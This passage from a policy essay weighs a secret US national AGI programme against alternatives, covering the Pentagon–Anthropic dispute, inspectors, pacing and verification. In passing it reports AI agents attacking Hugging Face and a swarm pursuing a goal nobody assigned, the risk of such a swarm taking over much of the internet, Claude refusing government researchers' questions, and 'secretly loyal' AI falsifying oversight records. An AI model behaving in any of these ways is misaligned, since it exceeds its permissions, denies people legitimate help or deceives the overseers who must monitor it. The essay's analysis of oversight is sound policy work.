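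A project on Aschenbrenner's scale would need so much money that more members of Congress would have to know about it. But their control could weaken if the project kept its customers, because a joint venture with revenue like Anthropic's could survive for some time after Congress cut off its funds.

### Checks that need many people

Several attempts to seize power have failed because ordinary people would not cooperate. When troops put Wolfgang Kapp in charge in Berlin in March 1920, civil servants refused to work for him and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up within days. In August 1991, members of a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow collapsed. In South Korea in December 2024, some of the soldiers whom President Yoon Suk Yeol sent to the National Assembly moved slowly, and legislators got in and voted down his martial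 law within hours.

AI would weaken some of these checks more than others.

| Check | What it depends on today | With an obedient AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers refuse to fire | Enough of them refusing | Disappears wherever machines replace them |
| Officials resign or leak | Plans passing through many offices | Much weaker, because few people see the plan |
| Workers strike | An economy that stops without them | Weaker as AI does more of the work |
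| Courts rule against the government | Officials carrying out the ruling | Judges still rule, but the systems may not obey |
| Congress withholds money | The government needing its approval | Weaker if the AI earns its own revenue |
| Voters remove a president | The loser leaving office | Survives only if soldiers or machines would make him leave |

An illegal plan is more likely to be exposed if it needs more people. Suppose each person who joins has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it. A plan that needs 1,000 people then has about a 63 percent chance of exposure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), while one that needs 20 people and a lot of software has about a 2 percent chance. These invented figures are only a rough guide because real conspirators influence each other, but AI would reduce the number of people who have to keep quiet.

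AI could also strengthen checks on those in command. Inspectors with good AI could read far more records than they can now. Developers could train military systems to refuse plainly illegal orders, as Forethought proposes. An officer might obey such orders for fear of losing their job, but that pressure would not apply to an AI system. This check would depend on who trained the system and whether its buyer would accept one that refuses orders.

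### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over almost exactly that in 2026. Most of the facts here come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin treats them as undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive hacking, but they forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered.

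In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. On 9 January Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

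Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the label would mark the company as a threat to national security, while using the act would imply that it was essential. Nobody has tested whether the act can force a company to sell on terms it has rejected.

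Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close".

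The Pentagon's constitutional argument is that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. This is similar to Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives. Amodei accepted the principle, saying publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and disputed only whether his company had to sell a product for every purpose.

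The technical concern was that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during an operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government later abandoned the claim that the company could manipulate a model already in military use. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use.

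Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his actions in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the procurement law in her case covers sabotage by adversaries. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader law of 2018. The majority found that the law requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each version in training. The judges also relied on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, according to Steptoe's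 *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had treated the same incident as trivial, because the agency was using the public model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about sabotage and deception, not a supplier's honest enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may turn a tool for dealing with hostile suppliers into one used against American companies whose restrictions get in the military's way.

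On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

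Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and he may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms.

The dispute suggests that chief executives do not already hold a veto over the military. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks failed, according to the same report, and Anthropic could not stop it. Today's companies can only decline to sell, though a company that owned a superintelligence might be in a stronger position.

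Anthropic's dispute with the government also shows how much a separate company helps to check it. Anthropic could refuse openly, and its lawsuits made emails and memos public. In a merged programme, a laboratory director who objected to a use of the AI could resign, but he would have no contract to enforce and could go to prison for explaining why he left.

The word "lawful" also restrains the Pentagon less than it seems to. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite its own directives. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and the main limit on what they learn from them has been the number of analysts. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) describe how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect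 and the dangers of applying AI to it. Congress could define by statute what is lawful, which would be more democratic than leaving it to either Hegseth or Amodei.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

A freedom-of-information lawsuit by The Intercept, an investigative news site, produced more evidence about what the Pentagon wants. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork, much of it redacted, from the deals that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and all four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions, so the companies were helping to develop military systems as well as selling software.

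One document, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this account. The request for the documents had excluded drafts, and none of the documents was labelled a draft. On 6 February, OpenAI and the government had both signed a paper agreeing to a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

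It remains unclear which version the two sides signed, but OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the language.

The request for "minimal refusal rates" has an innocent explanation. Public models refuse many legitimate tasks, as Hugging Face's staff found in July, and a military model that declined to discuss explosives would be of little use. But the phrase covers refusals to help unlawfully arrest a judge as well as refusals to discuss explosives. A better clause would ask for few refusals of ordinary military work and list the illegal acts that the model must always refuse.

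### Safeguards inside a merged project

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her safeguards mainly to prevent accidents, and says that the concentration of power in a government project is beyond her paper's scope, though she wants a planning team to prepare for "internal power grabs". It still matters whom her safeguards would stop, because a project that Congress approved on safety grounds might have no other safeguards.

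| Safeguard | Against a general who runs the project | Against the president |
|---|---|---|
| Any technical employee can halt a training run | Strong for about an hour, until seniors review it | Weak, since he can have the employee removed |
| A panel hears anonymous objections | Useful if its findings reach the board | Weak, unless Congress hears of them too |
| A board approves large training runs and some internal uses | Strong, because he needs its vote | Depends on whether he can dismiss members |
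| A special inspector general audits the project | Strong, with access to records and a line to Congress | Weak, since he can dismiss the inspector |
| A separate team estimates the risk at each stage | Weak, because it only advises | Weak |
| Limits on what AI may do in research | Fairly strong if the board sees the logs | Depends on the board |

Most of these checks would restrain a general if the president wanted them to, but restraining a president would depend on people he can replace. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model for appointing the board, and Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. He had dismissed about 17 inspectors general that January, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let him remove members of two independent labour boards while their lawsuits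 continued. The president also controls security clearances, and courts rarely review his decisions about them.

The board's narrow remit is a bigger problem. Hastings-Woodhouse limits it as far as possible to technical safety, partly to keep the board itself from becoming too powerful. Such a board would check whether the AI might escape human control, so it would approve an AI that reliably helped the president spy on his opponents.

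Somebody outside the president's control would therefore have to watch how he used the system. The best American precedent is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch on behalf of Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and Congress can remove him but the president cannot. In 1986, however, the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so an AI inspector on this model could examine the project but not order it to stop.

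An inspector without the power to stop anything could still make abuse harder to hide. Suppose the law required the project to send the inspector a continuous copy of the AI's instructions and activity, and required two officials from different agencies to approve any change in whom the AI obeys. A president could order his staff to cut off the copy, but Congress would find out while it, the courts and the armed forces could still act. The programme's secrecy makes this arrangement hard, because an inspector with a complete record would be a prime target for Chinese spies. The protection would fail if a secretly loyal AI produced the record.

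Forethought adds safeguards that do not rely on one inspector. It recommends that the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup. It also says government AI should follow the law rather than an individual, and independent auditors should search models for secret loyalties. A merged project would rule out having several suppliers.

### Whom the public trusts

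In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,400 US adults, 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The questions covered the government as a regulator and companies as developers, so the answers do not show which of them people would rather have build AGI.

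In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American leadership in technology, about 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and about 9 percent wanted AI developed as fast as possible even with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, and support for the rules might have been lower if it had.

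In Gallup's 2025 survey of confidence in institutions, 62 percent of Americans said they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 30 percent for the presidency, 24 percent for large technology companies and 10 percent for Congress. The survey was not about AI and came before the disputes of 2026. An advocate of the programme could still point to the military's lead over the companies. But a president would command the programme and a few members of Congress would oversee it, and the public has much less confidence in the presidency and Congress than in the military.

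## Other ways to organise the work

Most Americans distrust both the companies that build AI and the government that would take over from them. But there are proposals other than a secret programme or an unregulated race between companies, and they differ on who should build the systems, own them, inspect the work and have the power to stop it.

### An Apollo programme for AGI

Chessen and Martell want a national effort on AGI, but an open one under civilian leadership, like the Moon landings. They are not hostile to military AI, and Martell was the first head of the Pentagon office now called the Super Intelligence Office. They point to nuclear power, which by their count has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's trust, partly because people associated it with the bomb. They expect a secret, militarised AGI project to attract the same suspicion.

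Much of their programme has little to do with training the largest model. It would pay for AI education and for local offices that help small businesses use AI, modelled on the extension offices that have advised American farmers for more than a century. It would also collect data on how experts solve real problems, and fund safety research and power plants. This fits Ding's argument about spreading technology widely, and puts public money where companies have less reason to spend their own.

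Chessen and Martell don't say who would train the AGI, who would own it or who could halt it. In the original Apollo programme, companies built the spacecraft, while NASA owned them and decided when to fly. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 20 months, and it still met Kennedy's deadline. At the hearings that followed, Senator Walter Mondale revealed a harsh review of the capsule's builder that NASA had kept from Congress. An open programme can evidently stop during a race, but it still needs outsiders who ask awkward questions.

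They also hope that presenting the work as peaceful science would avoid a militarised race with China. That seems optimistic, because Apollo was a contest, and the Soviet Union ran a secret Moon programme in response. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, Beijing has reason to fear an American one even if civilians build it. Openness would mainly help Beijing judge how close the Americans were to succeeding.

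### A partnership with allies

In 2024 the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield suggested that the United States build frontier AI with its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. This is the last of four institutions described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024). His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed builds and several allies helped fund in return for contracts and access. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. The companies would share the profits. The project would begin with a pilot and grow if the pilot went well. Eventually it would absorb the remaining frontier projects, so it would end up about as centralised as Aschenbrenner's.

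Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven criteria, where 1 is best.

| Criterion | Private companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe from accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Does not fuel a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

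The ranks add up to 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the others, so by Belfield's ranking a national project is no better than leaving AI to the companies. But adding ranks treats every criterion as equally important, and the criteria about racing and conflict overlap. Counting those two as one would put the national project slightly ahead of the companies, at 13 to 14. Feasibility also differs from the other criteria, because a project can only have the other benefits if someone sets it up. Belfield says he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it.

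His reasons for preferring the allied project are better than the arithmetic. Several governments would have to see the evidence before a big decision, which would make it harder for one leader to plan a surprise attack or misuse the system at home. The partners would need risk assessments from each other anyway, and could send Beijing versions with the sensitive parts removed. The allies also have things Washington needs, including the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make advanced chips.

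The allies' influence would probably fade when it mattered most. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and consult the others, who could object or leave. Their threat to leave would be strong while the Americans still needed chips and money, but weak once the system was finished. This happened to Britain with the atomic bomb. In 1943 Washington promised not to use it without British consent, and in 1946 Congress cut off Britain's access to the technology. In June 2026 the export controls on Anthropic's models applied to British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones.

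Belfield's argument about cost has also weakened. In 2024 he thought a computing cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars might force a company to risk its survival, but the biggest American companies are now finding such sums without help from allies.

### Private companies under mandatory testing

Dario Amodei wants companies to keep building and owning the models, but he wants the state to be able to stop them. In June 2026 he asked for compulsory tests for risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He published a fuller plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

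The law Amodei proposes would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release, according to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* in the Spanish-language Diario TI. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees, as supervisors do in some large banks. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused.

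The power over companies' internal use of models would matter most, because a law that covered only sales would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's plan also addresses Aschenbrenner's fear of a chief executive becoming too powerful better than leaving the industry unregulated would, because inspectors would be inside the companies before anyone had a superintelligence.

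However, testing a model does not protect its weights from spies. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chip exports. These would slow Chinese developers but not stop theft, so Congress would also need to set compulsory security standards. Diario TI reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, which suggests that securing a lab takes a lot of work.

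A government with the power to block models could also use it to coerce companies. The administration that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, for example, could hold up Anthropic's next model until the company gave in on military contracts. To prevent this, Congress could require the regulator to publish its criteria and give its reasons, and let companies appeal to a court quickly. A president could still replace the regulator, as Trump has done at other agencies, but a blocked company could at least sue in public, unlike the director of a classified laboratory.

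Some supporters of regulation think the plan is too easy to evade. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a rule that a determined company couldn't game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses. Others think the plan doesn't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states would get there first and that companies can build AI safely. His essay explains the rules in more detail than his reasons for believing that companies can do this.

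Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in rules that make its rivals bear the costs of caution as well. Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the proposals' prospects may improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

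### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, this would mainly mean showing that people could still monitor the model.

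OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores from different companies are hard to compare, and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model that reasons for an hour before answering can solve problems it would fail if it answered at once, but its perplexity is the same in both cases. Thresholds based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss a dangerous improvement.

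OpenAI's plan differs from Amodei's mainly in relying on an agreement between companies rather than a law. OpenAI doesn't say who would check that companies kept to the limit or what would happen to one that broke it. It does identify why an agreement is needed. When it paused training in September, it didn't know whether its rivals were taking similar care. But OpenAI's plan would probably need the government's help too, because of antitrust law.

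OpenAI's limit is also incompatible with the secret programme's main purpose. A government seeking a decisive strategic advantage would want its AI to be as far ahead of everyone as possible. Altman and Brockman would forbid AI from getting extremely far ahead of people, even if it did exactly as its owner wished.

### Slowing down together

Amodei had first argued for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI was speeding up its own development and, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, but that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to study usefully.

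In July, frontier-company employees signed a letter asking the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Signing it therefore does not commit anyone to slowing down immediately, and coordinated slowing, or "pacing", does not mean stopping.

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. In that time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, each doubling of AI capability took half as long as the one before, and a developer eight months ahead ended up 21 times as capable as its rival. If the rule meant that no doubling could take less than three months, the same six doublings would take 30 months instead of just under 24, and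 the leader would be only about six times as capable as its rival. Researchers would also have three months to study the last generation of models, instead of 11 days.

Those figures apply only if both sides obey the rule. If the rival ignores it while the leader complies, the rival overtakes the leader before month 32. Pacing therefore depends heavily on verification.

#### What inspectors would have to check

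The size of training runs is the easiest thing to check from outside, because a large run needs many chips. Belfield describes a registry that would give every advanced chip an identity number and record who was responsible for it. Inspectors could also check roughly where new chips were. An inspector's computer would send a chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away.

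Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If a country had secretly moved a tenth of its registered chips to a forbidden project, checking 50 at random would catch at least one more than 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). But the method would miss smuggled chips that never entered the registry, and China increasingly makes its own chips. An agreement would therefore have to cover Chinese chip factories too.

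Amodei would rather limit what models can do than how much computing power is used. Capability limits make sense while algorithms keep improving, but compliance is much harder to check. The waiting period is even harder to enforce. An engineer who asks a forbidden model to improve training code uses very little computing power, and only someone who can read the company's internal records would notice. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. thezvi reports that the companies have so far withheld from evaluators some of the access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

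Beijing is very unlikely to let American evaluators read DeepSeek's internal messages, and Washington would not welcome Chinese evaluators at OpenAI. So while the United States could use capability limits and waiting periods at home, an agreement with China would probably have to begin with cruder limits on chips and training runs. IFP wants the two governments to use their new AI dialogue to prepare ways of verifying such an agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some theoretical support for trying, because in its model of the race, shared dangers such as misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

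#### How pacing affects the case for the programme

Aschenbrenner thinks that competing companies cannot slow down at the dangerous moment, and that the state must therefore merge them. A law that slowed them all would achieve much the same without a merger. A company that wanted three more months to check a model could take them, knowing that its American rivals would have to wait too.

But a domestic law would not slow China. If the American lead is four to seven months and each 90-day wait delayed the Americans by its full length, two waits would use up most or all of it. Amodei would address this by keeping China short of chips. Advocates of the programme can fairly say that it would give the Americans a bigger lead and so more time for such waits, though the merger would lengthen the lead only once and might prompt China to speed up.

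Advocates could also argue that a single project is easier to halt than four companies, which is true if somebody with the authority wants to halt it. But a secret military project would make an agreement with China much harder, because neither government could show the other that it was keeping its promises. If American leaders think they may one day want to slow down jointly with Beijing, they would have to count losing that option as a disadvantage of secrecy.

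### Public ownership and its opposite

Spencer Ackerman thinks the state should own the AI companies because an unaccountable "oligarch" should not own a weapon of mass destruction. Public ownership does not require military secrecy. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and sell electricity, and it remains a federal corporation that publishes its accounts. A similar AI corporation could keep the companies' engineers and customers while the public received the profits. Its directors could stop a training run, and Congress could question them in public.

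The weakest point is the description of AI as a weapon of mass destruction. If that is accurate, officials would want to hide a state-owned AI company's work, as they hide the details of nuclear weapons, and the openness would probably disappear. State ownership would also move power from the chief executives to the president. In spring 2025 Trump dismissed two of the Tennessee Valley Authority's directors, which left the board with too few members to make major decisions. Buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars, whereas taxing and inspecting them by law could secure some of the same benefits for far less.

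Adam Thierer rejects state control altogether, seeing it as an old mistake that people propose again in every technological revolution. The US takeover of telephone companies gives his view some support. The Post Office took them over in August 1918, raised the price of calls, and gave them back a year later. If the state stayed out, companies would build and own AI, outsiders would see what the companies chose to show them, and the main restraints would be customers, courts and existing law.

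Thierer's argument is strongest against state ownership and central management, and much weaker against a testing agency, which would do neither. Airlines and drug companies have remained private and inventive under strict safety rules. The fact that people have often called for control is weak evidence of whether they are right this time. Thierer also published his essay in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

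### Keeping the options open

Each of these designs depends on guesses about how dangerous AI is and how China will behave. In September 2026 RAND proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy, which would spend money now so that the government could choose later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*). The government would learn to track what the most advanced AI systems at home and abroad can do and where the computing power is. It would also develop technology for verifying agreements, train regulators, modernise the national security agencies, and write "break-glass" plans for a crisis. Meanwhile, companies would continue to build and own the models.

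RAND compares seven possible strategies, from a verified worldwide halt to free competition. One is for the United States to develop superintelligence with China and share control of it. Another is to build self-sufficient settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed. The secret programme most resembles "Dominance", in which the United States leads development and suppresses its rivals. RAND thinks acting alone may be sensible if one country can gain a decisive advantage and the United States can keep it. If danger is close, it favours strategies that buy time.

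This is a good way to handle uncertainty if the evidence arrives while the government can still act on it, but for some choices it may come too late. The government cannot protect model weights that China has already stolen, and a merger would take so long to arrange that Aschenbrenner wants officials to begin well before a crisis. A government can also collect information for years to avoid a hard decision. RAND's strategy would give officials better ways to stop a dangerous project, but it doesn't specify who must use them or when.

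Many of the preparations would be useful whichever strategy the government chose. Inspectors who understand frontier models could work for a testing agency or inside a national project, and chip tracking would help with both export controls and a treaty. Clark thinks current American policy is closest to free competition, which he compares to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

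### The designs compared

| Design | Centralised | Secret | Military | State-owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Yes | Yes | Yes, with companies doing much of the work | Partly, through a joint venture |
| Apollo-style effort (Chessen and Martell) | Partly: one programme that funds many projects | No | No, though it includes defence uses | Unclear |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Yes, eventually | The technology is, the project is not | Partly: security agencies guard it | Shared between governments and companies |
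| Mandatory testing (Amodei) | No | Company secrets, which inspectors can see | No | No |
| Limits agreed between companies (OpenAI) | No | Company secrets, with some shared measurements | No | No |
| Public ownership (Ackerman) | Only if the state merges the companies | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |
| No state control (Thierer) | No | Company secrets | No | No |
| Freedom of Action (RAND) | Not at first | No | No, though the armed forces prepare | No |
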